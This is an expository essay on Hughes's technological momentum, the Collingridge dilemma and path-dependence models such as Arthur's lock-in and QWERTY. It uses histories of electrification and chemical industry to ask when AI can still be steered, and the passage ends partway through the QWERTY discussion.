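# Technological momentum, the Collingridge dilemma and the window for steering AI

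## The question of when a technology can still be steered

Technological momentum and the Collingridge dilemma both concern when a society can still change the direction of a technology. The American historian Thomas Hughes argued that society shapes a technical system while it is young, but that the system gains momentum as it matures and shapes society in turn. The British technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change only while nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Both studied older technologies, Hughes mainly electricity. Their ideas matter for artificial intelligence because much of the case for acting early assumes that acting later will be harder.

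### An early choice and a late one

Japan's electricity supply shows how the same choice can be easy at one time and difficult at another. Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, and its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz. Early engineers had no standard frequency. Westinghouse's first workable generating unit, built in the United States in 1886, ran at about 133 hertz, according to *50Hz Frequency History*. In 1895 Tokyo Electric Light, a private utility, installed 50-hertz generators from the German firm AEG. Two years later Osaka Electric Light installed 60-hertz generators from the American firm General Electric. Either company could have matched the other by ordering a different generator.

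*Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* (2024) recounts how equipment that people had already bought hindered later attempts to undo the split. In 1914 a government committee recommended 50 hertz for the whole country. But Osaka by then had five times as much capacity at 60 hertz as at 50, wartime demand for power took priority, and in 1919 the government accepted both standards. The earthquake of 1923 blacked out Tokyo. Osaka and Nagoya had power to spare but could not send it, partly because of the difference in frequency. The next year a team of specialists estimated that unification would cost 24 million yen at 60 hertz or 37 million at 50, and the government could not afford either.

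In March 2011 another earthquake caused ten days of rolling blackouts in Tokyo, while western Japan again had surplus power. A year later a government agency estimated that extending 60 hertz nationwide would cost about 10 trillion yen for the power suppliers' equipment alone, and dismissed the idea as unrealistic (Kyodo News, *Unifying Japan's power frequencies would cost 10 trillion yen*, 2012). Factories with their own generators or motors would also have had to replace equipment. The yen lost most of its value between the two estimates, so their ratio greatly exaggerates the real increase.

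One feature of a system can be fixed while others can still be changed, as was true of Japanese electricity in 1914. The same committee also recommended a standard voltage for long-distance lines, and the utilities had almost completely adopted one by the end of the 1920s, probably because there was little to replace. Tokyo had received its first line of more than 100 kilovolts only in 1913. The buyers of the 1890s were not careless, because hardly anyone in 1895 had reason to ask whether Tokyo and Osaka would one day need to share power. The earliest plans for national grids date from around the 1920s.

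### Machines, firms, laws and habits

A power grid's frequency is hard to change because so much besides the generator depends on it. Historians of technology therefore study the sociotechnical system, meaning machines together with the firms, laws, skills and habits that make them work. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes listed the parts of an electric power system as turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids, but also utility management, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion. Sociotechnical systems with wide reach and high capital cost, such as electric power systems, railways and telephone networks, are called large technical systems.

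The parts interact, so a change to one often causes trouble in another. Hughes's example is the ship, whose builders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones during the nineteenth century and later installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the currents disturbed the magnetic compass, which had worked well enough on wooden ships, and the error became serious once naval guns could fire over long distances. The inventor Elmer Sperry and several rivals solved the problem with the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields. But few established manufacturers would abandon a product line in which they had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so Sperry repeatedly had to found a company as well as invent a device.

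The person studying a technological system partly decides where it ends. The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* points out that the telephone system can mean just the wires and exchanges, or can also include the businesses, laws and changes in private life that followed. This choice affects any judgment of how fixed a technology is, since the wires may be easy to replace and the laws hard to change, or the reverse.

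### Determinism and social shaping

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. *Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), splits this view into two claims. The first is that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence. The steam mill comes after the hand mill because it needs knowledge, metalworking skill and capital that earlier societies lacked. As evidence, Heilbroner cited inventions that several people make at about the same time, the rarity of sudden leaps, and experts' ability to predict the broad course of technical progress. The second claim is that a given technology imposes a pattern on society, at least at work. A steam-driven factory, for example, needs operatives who keep to its schedule and managers who supervise them. Heilbroner did not think technology determined a society's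 politics, since the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so he accepted only a "soft determinism".

The opposing view is that society shapes technology. Its defenders point out that engineers usually have several workable designs to choose from, and that geography, law, money and the relative power of social groups help decide which one survives. Hughes's comparison of London with Chicago in the early twentieth century is strong evidence for this view, because the two cities had access to the same machines but built very different electricity systems. Chicago had one consolidated supply from a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities using 10 different frequencies and 24 voltage levels for distribution, and its electricity was expensive. British science and engineering were as good as any other country's. Hughes traced the difference to a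 series of laws Parliament passed from 1882 onwards, which kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments that would have lost control over any larger system.

The social view can also go too far. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected that, taken literally, it implies that machines themselves make no difference and that the historian need only find out who held power. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) describes the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify, and between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600. Nobody had planned that result. Winner concluded that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and that the original flexibility "vanishes for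 all practical purposes" once they have made their first commitments in equipment, investment and habit. The history of Japanese voltages suggests that this is too strong, since utilities there agreed on a standard about three decades after they began selling power.

Scholars now mostly favour social shaping, while politicians and AI developers tend to present AI as an outside force to which people must adapt, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). The article's main example is an October 2025 lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy in response to job losses. Those measures would change how society absorbs AI but do little to change what developers build. If determinism were wholly true, people could only adapt in this way, and the question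 of when to steer AI would hardly arise.

### Hughes and Collingridge

Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) took a degree in mechanical engineering and then a doctorate in European history, and taught at the University of Pennsylvania from 1973. A course on power-plant design had influenced him. Its teacher, Frederick Morse, insisted that engineers treat a power system as a whole and consider its financial and political surroundings, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes*. Hughes's best-known book, *Networks of Power* (1983), compares electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) points out the book's underlying assumption that the history of any large-scale technology can be studied as a history of systems. Hughes wanted to explain why the same inventions led to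 different systems in different places, and why those systems, once large, tended to keep their course.

*Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of a later collection of essays, describes technological momentum (the tendency of a mature system to keep its direction) as Hughes's position between determinism and the social view. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes rejected the picture of technology as a juggernaut that drags a helpless society behind it. But Hughes also spoke of a burden of technological history, meaning that people have to live with machines that others designed for other purposes and in other circumstances. The example was the large American car, which was a product of cheap fuel and which drivers still owned when fuel became scarce.

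David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Hughes wanted to explain the past, whereas Collingridge wanted to help governments and companies choose among technologies whose social effects they cannot foresee. The book's central problem is the dilemma of control, also called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology while it is young but know too little about its effects, and by the time they know enough, changing it has become expensive and slow.

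### AI as a stack of four layers

AI is also a sociotechnical system, but its borders are especially vague, so it is easier to discuss as a stack of four layers. The hardware layer, at the bottom, consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power supply that runs them. The model layer sits above it. A model is a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, in a process called training, until it turns an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer or computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The product layer comes next and consists of chatbots, coding tools and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user), and the technical standards that connect them to one another and to older software. The institutional layer, at the top, consists of the organisations that arrange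 their work around AI, the laws and contracts that apply to it, and the habits of the people who use it.

Layers of the stack affect one another in both directions. A shortage of electricity can limit which models developers train, and a privacy law can limit what they train them on. Steering AI also means something different in each layer. In the hardware layer it may mean deciding where a data centre goes or who may buy the chips; in the model layer, changing how a model behaves; in the product layer, agreeing on a standard; and in the institutional layer, settling who pays when an AI system causes damage. Malleability, the degree to which people can change a technology's design, uses and rules at acceptable cost, need not be the same for all of these, just as it was not the same for voltage and frequency in Japan. The question "Is it too late to shape AI?" therefore has no single answer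 unless one specifies which part of AI and in what respect.

### The argument for acting now

The case for early action on AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can still shape AI at acceptable cost.
2. That cost rises as companies and governments build AI into infrastructure and institutions.
3. People know enough now to aim interventions well.
4. So the time to act is now.

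Each premise can fail separately. If AI is already so entrenched that no affordable change would make a difference, premise 1 is false and it is too late to act early. What is affordable also depends on who has to pay. In 1924 the Japanese government had an estimate of the cost of moving to a single electrical frequency, and it dropped the idea because it could not afford it. If premise 2 is false, there is no hurry, because a society could wait, learn more and act later at the same cost. If premise 3 is false, a government that acts today may build the wrong rule into the system, and that rule could prove as hard to remove as the problem it was meant to solve.

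Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the added difficulty of making a change after a delay outweigh the value of what people would learn in the meantime. Premise 2 holds whether that difficulty doubles every year or rises slowly over thirty years, but the two cases call for very different timetables. A window for steering exists when people know enough to aim a change well and the change is still practical to make. The argument assumes that this window is open for AI today and is closing.

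Hughes's work bears on premises 1 and 2, since it deals with how systems settle and how far people can redirect them afterwards. Collingridge's work bears on premises 2 and 3 and puts them in tension, because people learn what a technology does largely by using it widely, and wide use also makes it hard to change.

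## What Hughes meant by technological momentum

Hughes wrote about technological momentum from 1969 to 1994 and never settled on one definition. In the best-known version, a mature system has a mass, made up of machines, organisations and skills, as well as a rate of growth and a direction. The greater the mass and the faster the growth, the harder the system is to redirect.

### How the definition changed

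Hughes introduced the term in 1969, in an article about the German chemical industry. He described momentum as "a compelling dynamic force" with two components, "the drive to produce and the drive to create", as Shields recounts in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (2007). A company wanted to use its expensive equipment, and its chemists and engineers wanted new problems to work on. At this stage Hughes attributed momentum to a single technology.

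In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes attributed momentum to the whole technological system and extended the comparison with physics. The momentum of a moving object is its mass multiplied by its velocity, so a heavy or fast object takes a large force or a long time to stop. In Hughes's version, a system's mass consists of its machines, buildings and other physical objects. Its velocity is how fast it grows, and its direction is the goals its managers pursue. People whose skills suit the system also add to its momentum, as do the companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools around it.

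Hughes never gave these quantities units, and the comparison fails in one important way. A huge system that has stopped growing has no velocity and so, strictly, no momentum, but it may still be very hard to change. Japan's two electrical frequencies, for example, would be no easier to unify if demand for power stopped rising. Physicists call this resistance inertia, and it depends on mass alone. Hughes used both words, even writing of an "inertia of directed motion", and so conflated two claims, either of which could be true of a system without the other. The first is that a mature system tends to keep expanding in the same direction, and the second is that it resists attempts to change it.

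Hughes's last full statement is the 1994 essay "Technological Momentum", which Johnson and Wetmore (2009) reprinted in *Technology and Society*. The essay's main example is the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), which General Electric founded in 1905. EBASCO held shares in many local electricity companies, raised money for them, designed and built their plants, and often linked neighbouring networks with high-voltage lines. General Electric learned through EBASCO what equipment those companies needed, and then sold it to them.

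Outside forces did much to shape this business in its early years. Competition from alternating current forced direct-current companies to replace their generators or fail. Rising land prices drove new power stations out of city centres, and state regulators took over from city regulators as the networks spread. By the 1920s EBASCO rivalled a large railway company in capital, customers and influence on government. Electrical engineers, the schools that trained them, and many industries and towns had an interest in its growth. Hughes thought that by then only an event as large as the Great Depression could change its course.

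In the 1994 essay, Hughes names four things that give a system momentum: acquired skill and knowledge, special-purpose machines and processes, very large physical structures, and bureaucracy. Skill can outlast the system in which people acquired it. When main-line railway construction in the United States levelled off late in the nineteenth century, many railway engineers went on to build subways and elevated lines in congested cities, using what they knew about bridges and tunnels.

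### Phases of growth

In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting list Hughes's overlapping phases as invention, expansion, growth, momentum and style, and add later phases for systems that are already mature.

Hughes distinguished radical inventions, which start a new system, from conservative inventions, which improve or extend an existing one. Mature systems mostly produce conservative ones. Systems also expand through what Hughes called transfer, in which people take a technology to a new place and adapt it. Robert Fulton's steamboats show what happens without the adaptation. Their long, narrow, deep hulls and efficient low-pressure engines worked well on the Hudson River. Fulton's associates built similar boats at Pittsburgh for the Mississippi, which was shallow, muddy and full of sandbars. By 1818, Hughes writes, local builders had displaced those boats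 with broad, shallow ones that had high-pressure engines. The new engines were lighter and had power in reserve for strong currents. They wasted fuel, but wood was cheap there.

Style is the character a system takes on in a particular place. In 1916, for example, Charles Merz, the engineer who did most to plan Britain's national grid, urged a network of fairly short lines between closely spaced industrial districts. He called this "right for England because it is England", not a copy of America or Germany. It is hard to see why style should come last, since the Mississippi steamboat had its style almost from the start.

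During the growth phase, engineers and managers spend much of their time on reverse salients. In military usage, a reverse salient is a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. Hughes used the term for any component that lags and holds back a whole system. The magnetic compass on iron ships was one example, and high-voltage transmission produced another. Doubling the voltage of a power line halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the energy lost as heat in the wires to a quarter. But as engineers raised voltages further, power began to escape between the lines. Three engineers working separately, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell University, solved this problem.

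A reverse salient can be a technical problem, a shortage of finance or the opposition of a local government. Shields proposes keeping the phrase "critical problem" for the purely technical ones, and suggests four conditions for calling something a reverse salient: the system is expanding, people can identify the obstacle, they cannot reach an important goal without removing it, and the obstacle is specific to that system. A nationwide lack of capital would not meet the last condition. A reverse salient is probably an opportunity for anyone who hopes to steer a system, because the builders need a solution and have not yet committed to one.

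The other term that matters for the growth of electricity systems is load factor. The load on a power station is the amount of power its customers are drawing at a given moment, and the load factor compares the average load over a period with the highest:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A station whose customers draw 10,000 kilowatts at the busiest moment of the year and 3,000 on average has a load factor of 30 per cent. Utilities could not store electricity, so they had to own enough equipment for the peak and pay for it all year. At a load factor of 20 per cent, a utility sells 1,752 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of peak demand (8,760 hours × 0.2). At 40 per cent it sells 3,504, and the equipment cost per kilowatt-hour halves.

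A utility can raise its load factor by finding customers who need power at different times. Suppose a residential district draws 100 kilowatts in the evening and 10 in mid-morning, and a factory draws 20 in the evening and 100 in mid-morning. Separate power stations would need 200 kilowatts of capacity in total, but a shared one would need only 120. Hughes describes other advantages of a large network in *Managing Change*. Its managers can run the most efficient stations all day and the others only at peak times, and can rely on coal when water is scarce and on water when it is abundant. The owners of a large network therefore had good reason to expand it.

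### London and Chicago

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, put this reasoning into practice. In the late 1890s, the city's largest users of electricity were the streetcar and elevated railway companies. The historian Harold Platt told PBS that the street railways could not raise money because they were so entangled in political disputes over their franchises. Insull offered to supply their power and to finance the stations that would generate it. Once he had the contract, he could raise the money for Fisk Street, the first really large generating station. This helped give Chicago's consolidated system its high load factor and low costs.

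Greater London's 65 electricity utilities had about 70 generating stations, averaging just over 5,000 kilowatts, and 49 different types of supply system. Hughes points out that a Londoner's toaster, office lights, street lamps and evening reading lamp might each use a different kind of electricity. The load factor was low, and people used little electricity compared with those in large American and German cities. British engineers blamed the laws that confined supply to local districts. Their professional institution complained that the district boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin".

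Hughes explains why the local authorities defended those boundaries. Either district would have difficulty regulating a utility with power stations in one and transformers in the other. An authority that wanted to take its supply into public ownership might be able to buy only a power station without lines, or lines without a power station. Some authorities had also invested in gas lighting or small electricity works of their own. In 1904 and 1905 Merz tried to create a coherent supply for all of London, but Parliament refused the powers needed to lay cables and place equipment in public streets. David Lloyd George, the future prime minister, told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics and not of engineering.

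Merz later changed the argument. A wartime report of 1917, which he largely wrote, presented a national electricity system as necessary for industry to survive. An Act of 1919 set up a framework for regional cooperation but gave no one the power to enforce it. In 1926 Parliament finally passed the law that created the Grid, the world's first national supply system.

London fits the idea of momentum less neatly than Chicago does. Chicago's system behaved as expected, since each large customer made the next expansion cheaper. But London's system was small, divided and inefficient, and reformers still needed more than twenty years to reorganise it. Hughes counted organisations as part of a system's mass, so his definition can include the local authorities that blocked reform. But if they count, the amount of machinery is a poor guide to how hard a system will be to change.

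### From ammonia to petrol

Hughes's original case was the German chemical company BASF. In 1913 BASF began making ammonia, a raw material for both fertiliser and explosives, by the Haber-Bosch process. This process uses a catalyst to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and very high pressure. During the First World War a naval blockade cut off Germany's imports, and BASF rapidly built very large plants. After the war it could make far more ammonia than it could sell, and many of its engineers and skilled workers had too little to do.

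Carl Bosch, who had helped invent the process and now headed the company's managing board, looked with colleagues for other uses for the equipment and expertise. In 1923 they began producing methanol, an industrial alcohol, by combining hydrogen with carbon monoxide in similar conditions. Next they turned to making petrol from coal. According to Stranges, the chemist Friedrich Bergius had developed a method of doing this between 1910 and 1925. Krammer explains that it involved adding large amounts of hydrogen to coal at 200 to 700 times normal air pressure and 400 to 600 degrees Celsius. Few companies had as much experience of such conditions as BASF. BASF became part of the chemical group IG Farben in 1925, and the group began producing petrol at its Leuna works in 1927.

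The project took more of BASF's research money than any other in the 1920s. Leuna was producing 70,000 tons of petrol a year by late 1929, which disappointed the executives, and 100,000 tons by 1931. By then the Depression had ruined the market. In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, IG Farben signed a contract to supply synthetic petrol to the German state. Prosecutors at Nuremberg cited this contract as evidence that the company's officials had conspired with the Nazis to wage war, but the tribunal did not uphold the conspiracy charge. Hughes did not claim to refute the charge, but he offered a different explanation. He argued that the company had invested so much in high-pressure chemistry, and had so many people committed to it, that managers accepted the one customer who could keep Leuna running.

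The historian Peter Hayes has since revised this account. In *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, he calls Hughes's article "excellent and path-breaking" but says that the treatment in his book *Industry and Ideology* (1987) supersedes it. He compares Bosch with Krauch, another leading scientist and executive at the company. The two admired each other and shared technical interests, but Bosch held liberal economic views and opposed the Nazis, while Krauch became a nationalist and worked for the regime. If equipment and expertise had determined the company's politics, one would expect the two men to have taken similar positions. Hayes concludes that Bosch, despite opposing the Nazis, unintentionally prepared the way for them to recruit both Krauch and the chemical industry.

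This leaves Hughes with a narrower thesis. The investment in high-pressure chemistry gave IG Farben something a rearming government wanted and its managers a reason to seek a guaranteed buyer. The investment does not explain why one of them served the regime and another opposed it. Hayes also cites evidence, including a history of German synthetic fuel, that IG Farben had not recovered its costs by 1945. So the money the petrol earned can't explain why the company persisted, although its managers may have expected the petrol to pay for itself.

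An American case in the 1994 essay suggests a further limit. The United States also needed nitrogen compounds in the First World War, and the government began a hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power a production process that used enormous amounts of electricity. The war ended before the nitrogen plants were ready, leaving the government with a very large dam and no obvious use for it. Henry Ford proposed an industrial complex stretching 75 miles along the river, but supporters of public power and rival private interests blocked the plan. In 1933 the dam became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public programme for electricity, flood control and regional development. The war had left both Germany and the United States with surplus capacity, and engineers in both countries searched for ways to use it. Momentum may explain the search, but political differences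 explain much better why the German plant ended up serving rearmament and the American one served rural development.

### Determinism and autonomous technology

Hughes accepted something like determinism for mature systems but not for young ones. He also differed from strict determinists in thinking that whole systems, rather than machinery alone, shape society. EBASCO's generators allowed factory owners to put a motor on each machine and rearrange the factory floor, but the system that brought this about also included bankers, managers and engineers with their own plans.

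Autonomous technology, the idea that technology develops under its own power and outside human control, is an even stronger claim. Hughes rejected it in a 1987 chapter on large technological systems, writing that they "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". American electricity companies looked autonomous between the world wars, but technical problems that arose in the 1950s slowed them down.

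People sometimes create momentum on purpose. After the Second World War, some leading Manhattan Project scientists expected the United States to stop producing atomic weapons, but General Leslie Groves, the project's director, wanted production to continue. Between 1945 and 1947 he expanded the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, persuaded General Electric to run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and paid for new national laboratories and university research. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that the Reagan administration organised in 1983, had strong support almost from the beginning because it gave contracts to companies and laboratories that had already built missiles and nuclear weapons. This second example qualifies Hughes's rule that young systems are the easiest to shape, because a new programme can gain momentum from existing organisations.

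Others have read Hughes as closer to determinism. The historian Eugene Ferguson took the 1969 article to mean that a technological system has its own logic, which leads to a determined but not necessarily predictable outcome. *Momentum*, an essay on Simon Fraser University's website, argues that large systems have "deterministic features" and that even governments have trouble steering them. One of its examples is the American car industry, whose commitment to large vehicles seemed to be leading it to disaster.

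Hughes used the same industry to show that momentum "is not irresistible". Petrol prices rose after the 1973 oil embargo, American drivers bought small imported cars, and environmental campaigners won laws on pollution and fuel economy that the manufacturers had opposed. The manufacturers then began to make smaller, cleaner cars. But when Los Angeles officials later proposed much stronger environmental measures, oil refiners, car makers, trade unions and motorists joined forces against them. Hughes concluded that a system with great momentum can change direction if several of its components come under pressure. He had warned in *Networks of Power* that technical components may "snap back into their earlier shape" if reformers change only those components.

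### Whether momentum is a cause

Uekötter (2022) writes in *Let's Talk about Momentum* that Hughes came close to arguing in a circle, since growth produces momentum and momentum produces more growth. This objection is not decisive by itself. Interest increases the balance of a savings account and a larger balance earns more interest, but this is not circular reasoning, because one can measure the balance and the interest separately. Similarly, one can use load factor to calculate how much a new type of customer will lower an electricity network's cost per unit before finding out whether the network grows. Economists study such effects as increasing returns, and the costs to users of leaving an established technology as switching costs.

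A more serious difficulty is that the explanation can be circular. If the only evidence of IG Farben's momentum is that it kept making petrol, momentum cannot explain why it did. The historian would have to identify the specialised equipment, the people whose skills had no other use and the organisations with something to lose, and then show that these influenced the decision to continue. Hughes did part of this for BASF by describing the idle plant and staff before describing what managers did with them.

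The way Hughes draws the boundary of a system creates another problem. In his 1994 essay, he defines the environment as whatever influences a system, or responds to it, without being under its control. He then suggests that a state regulator belongs to the EBASCO system if EBASCO greatly influences it, and to the environment if not. But if every organization a growing company comes to dominate is then counted as part of its system, the finding that mature systems depend less on their environment is partly true by definition. To avoid this, one would have to keep the boundary fixed from the start.

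Shields tries to make the idea more exact with a "momentum profile", which records how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems and its own past, which goals that momentum serves, and which forces are increasing or reducing it. For American air travel in 2007, the profile shows large but steady momentum, with fuel and security costs working against high passenger demand. The profile is a useful checklist, but it contains no measurement. Hughes's work therefore supports the premise that systems become harder to change as they grow, but it does not indicate how quickly.

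A system may also last without momentum, because it still serves its users well, because nobody has seriously tried to change it, or because outside demand continues. Continued demand could explain much of the German case. Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented a different way of making liquid fuel from coal at a research institute in the Ruhr in 1923, and German companies built plants for both processes in the 1930s. The government was preparing for war and wanted petrol from any source, including a process that had no connection to BASF's surplus ammonia plants.

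People could redirect a mature system without momentum about as easily as a new one, even if it were old, large and expensive. If demand collapsed, its owners would close specialised plants as readily as general-purpose ones, and would not look for new products to make in them. If a law changed one component, the companies and professions connected with the others would adapt without much resistance. Evidence of momentum has to come from an actual attempt to redirect the system, because a system that nobody has tried to change might have great momentum or none.

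Shields finds no obvious momentum in the arrangements that ended the great fires once common in American cities, which makes them a possible example of a system without it. Many manufacturers, local fire services, water suppliers and engineers contributed to them over a long period without any central manager. But Shields traces only how the arrangements grew and does not test what would happen if someone tried to replace them.

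EBASCO is a better test. It was among the most powerful electricity holding companies a few years before 1935, when Congress prohibited such companies from combining utilities whose networks did not physically adjoin. The Roosevelt administration got the law through fairly easily. Hughes could answer that the Depression had turned the public against holding companies and was the sort of large event needed to overcome momentum. That is plausible, but a historian who already knows that a system changed can nearly always find some event big enough to explain it. The law's effect was also limited, because it broke up the ownership of the utilities but left their generators, power lines and customers where they were.

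## Why established technologies become hard to change

An established technology can be hard to change for six separate reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Removing one may leave the others in place, as happened when Congress broke up the electricity holding companies.

### Six sources of rigidity

Sunk investment is money an owner has already spent and cannot recover. It favours old equipment because its owner pays only to run it, while a buyer of new equipment must also pay for the equipment itself. Suppose an old power station costs 6 pence in fuel and labour for each unit of electricity. A new one would cost 3 pence to run, plus 4 pence to repay the cost of building it. It makes sense for the owner to keep the old station until it wears out, or until more expensive fuel or a tax pushes its running cost above 7 pence.

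Switching costs are the future costs of leaving an established technology. They are separate from sunk investment, which has already been made, so a user can face one without the other. A company that rents its accounting software has no investment to protect, but to change supplier it would still have to transfer its records and endure weeks of disruption. Conversion tools reduce switching costs, as does good timing, because a user who must soon replace the old technology will bear some of these costs in any case.

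Some technologies also become more valuable to each user as others adopt them. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a gauge that many connecting railways use. Wide use can also improve a technology directly, because its makers learn from experience. The advantage of a large network is weaker when a new technology is compatible with it and does not need a network of its own. The advantage of experience is weaker when there is little left to learn.

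Different technologies come to depend on one another. Collingridge called a technology entrenched when so much else depends on it that changing it means changing many other things. For example, the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked Britain's small railway wagons in 1915 as suited to the light traffic of an earlier time, but a railway that bought longer wagons would also have needed sidings and loading points to fit them. A stable connection between the parts reduces this problem. A household can replace a lamp without rewiring the house because the old and new lamps fit the same socket.

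Skills also tie people to a technology, and unlike a machine, a skill cannot be sold. Employers have little reason to pay for retraining that workers could take to another job. This obstacle shrinks as older workers retire, if schools teach newcomers the alternative. A government or a very large employer can also pay for retraining that smaller employers will not.

Finally, companies, professions and officials who benefit from a technology may lobby to keep it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling stress Collingridge's concern that such groups also influence the experts who assess the technology. In the 1930s, for instance, one leading authority's findings determined an official limit for safe lead exposure, and the limit was wrong. Collingridge thought that competition could add to the rigidity, because rival firms may focus on perfecting the same technology and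 stop exploring others. Independent scrutiny and money for dissenting experts weaken this source of rigidity, and compensating people who would lose from a change may give them less reason to resist it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Benefits that grow with the number of users can decide which of two technologies prevails, even without lobbying. The economist W. Brian Arthur demonstrated this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), using a model whose best-known version appeared in 1989. In the model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order, as their obsolete equipment wears out, and they keep their choice for good. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each person also benefits more from a technology the more people have already chosen it.

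Suppose that adopters value their preferred option at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value:

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own preference, so one option's lead over the other rises and falls at random, as if by coin toss. The critical lead is the strength of preference divided by the benefit per earlier adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. When A is 20 adopters ahead, the added value of its extra users exactly cancels the other group's preference for B. If ties go to the leader, everyone then chooses A, and its lead grows with every arrival. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the two critical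 leads, one for A and one for B, as absorbing barriers, meaning that once the process reaches either one, it cannot go back.

This market locks in after 400 adoptions on average, because a coin-tossing process takes an average of 20² = 400 steps to get 20 away from its starting point. An observer who knows all the values but not the order of arrival can predict that one option will win, but not which. If each earlier adopter added only 0.05, the critical lead would be 40 and lock-in would take 1,600 adoptions on average. If popularity made an option less attractive, A and B would keep sharing the market. Hydroelectric power can work like this, because developers use the best dam sites first.

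The model also gives the cost of steering at different times. Suppose a government wants A to win and acts before anyone has adopted either option. It can ensure that A wins by paying any of the first 20 adopters who prefer B to choose A instead. The first such adopter requires a payment of 2, and later ones require less because A is already ahead. The payments total 10.5 on average.

If B leads by 100, the government must pay 8 to win back one adopter who prefers A, and a payment of 7 achieves nothing. An adopter who prefers B requires 12. To make A lock in instead, the government must steer the next 120 adopters, at a total cost of about 525. If B leads by 500, winning back one adopter who prefers A costs 48, and making A lock in costs about 12,500. The total rises much faster than the lead because the government must win over more people and pay each of them more. A government that reduced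 B's lead from 100 to 19 and then withdrew would have spent most of the money, and A would have only one chance in 40 of winning.

Arthur concluded that under these conditions timing becomes "all-important". But early action is easy partly because nobody has learned much yet, and Arthur acknowledged that a technology's eventual benefits may be hard to establish. This example also gives no reason to prevent lock-in. If 1,000 people have all chosen A, the next adopter gets 110 or 108 from joining them, compared with only 60 if the 1,000 had divided equally. Rigidity alone therefore doesn't prove that a society has made a mistake.

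### What the model leaves out

Lock-in does harm when people settle on an option that is worse in the long run. In Arthur's example, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and would be the better choice after 30 adoptions. Each person in turn chooses A, so B never gets enough users to overtake it. Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that economists had believed markets choose the best technology, and that Arthur's work made this belief conditional.

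The result depends on what people know and whether they can act together. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that if adopters in this example know the figures and expect many others to follow, they can all choose B from the start. If only later adopters get the higher value, everyone would prefer to wait, and the model does not explain why anyone goes first. Someone who held the patent on B could solve both problems by selling it at a loss to early users and recovering the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer low rents to the first firms in a new business district.

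But foresight does not always help. Arthur noted that when people expect a technology to win, they may choose it for that reason alone, even if they have little evidence for the expectation. The outcome then depends on who can make a convincing promise, and a large established company may be better able to do this than the owner of a better new technology.

Arthur's adopters also never switch, either individually or as a group. In a market where 1,000 people use A, a new technology with no users would have to offer the next adopter more than 110. If all 1,000 could switch at once, they would still benefit from using the same technology as each other, and the new technology would only have to beat A by enough to cover the switching costs. Arthur gives the example of an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Paying individual drivers to use the other side would be useless,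 but a government could move everyone on the same day.

The model omits better newcomers, organised switching and owners with money to invest, all of which make late change easier than it implies. It also omits sunk investment and lobbying, which make late change harder. The figures of 525 and 12,500 therefore illustrate how costs can accelerate, but they are not estimates of the cost of changing any real technology.

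### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known evidence for harmful lock-in comes from the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) argued that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong keyboard. Christopher Sholes developed the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s for a machine whose metal typebars jammed if neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered typewriters without typebars, some with a layout called "Ideal", whose main row of ten letters could spell over 70 per cent of English words.

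David attributed QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could now change a layout cheaply, but typists found it hard to unlearn one, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

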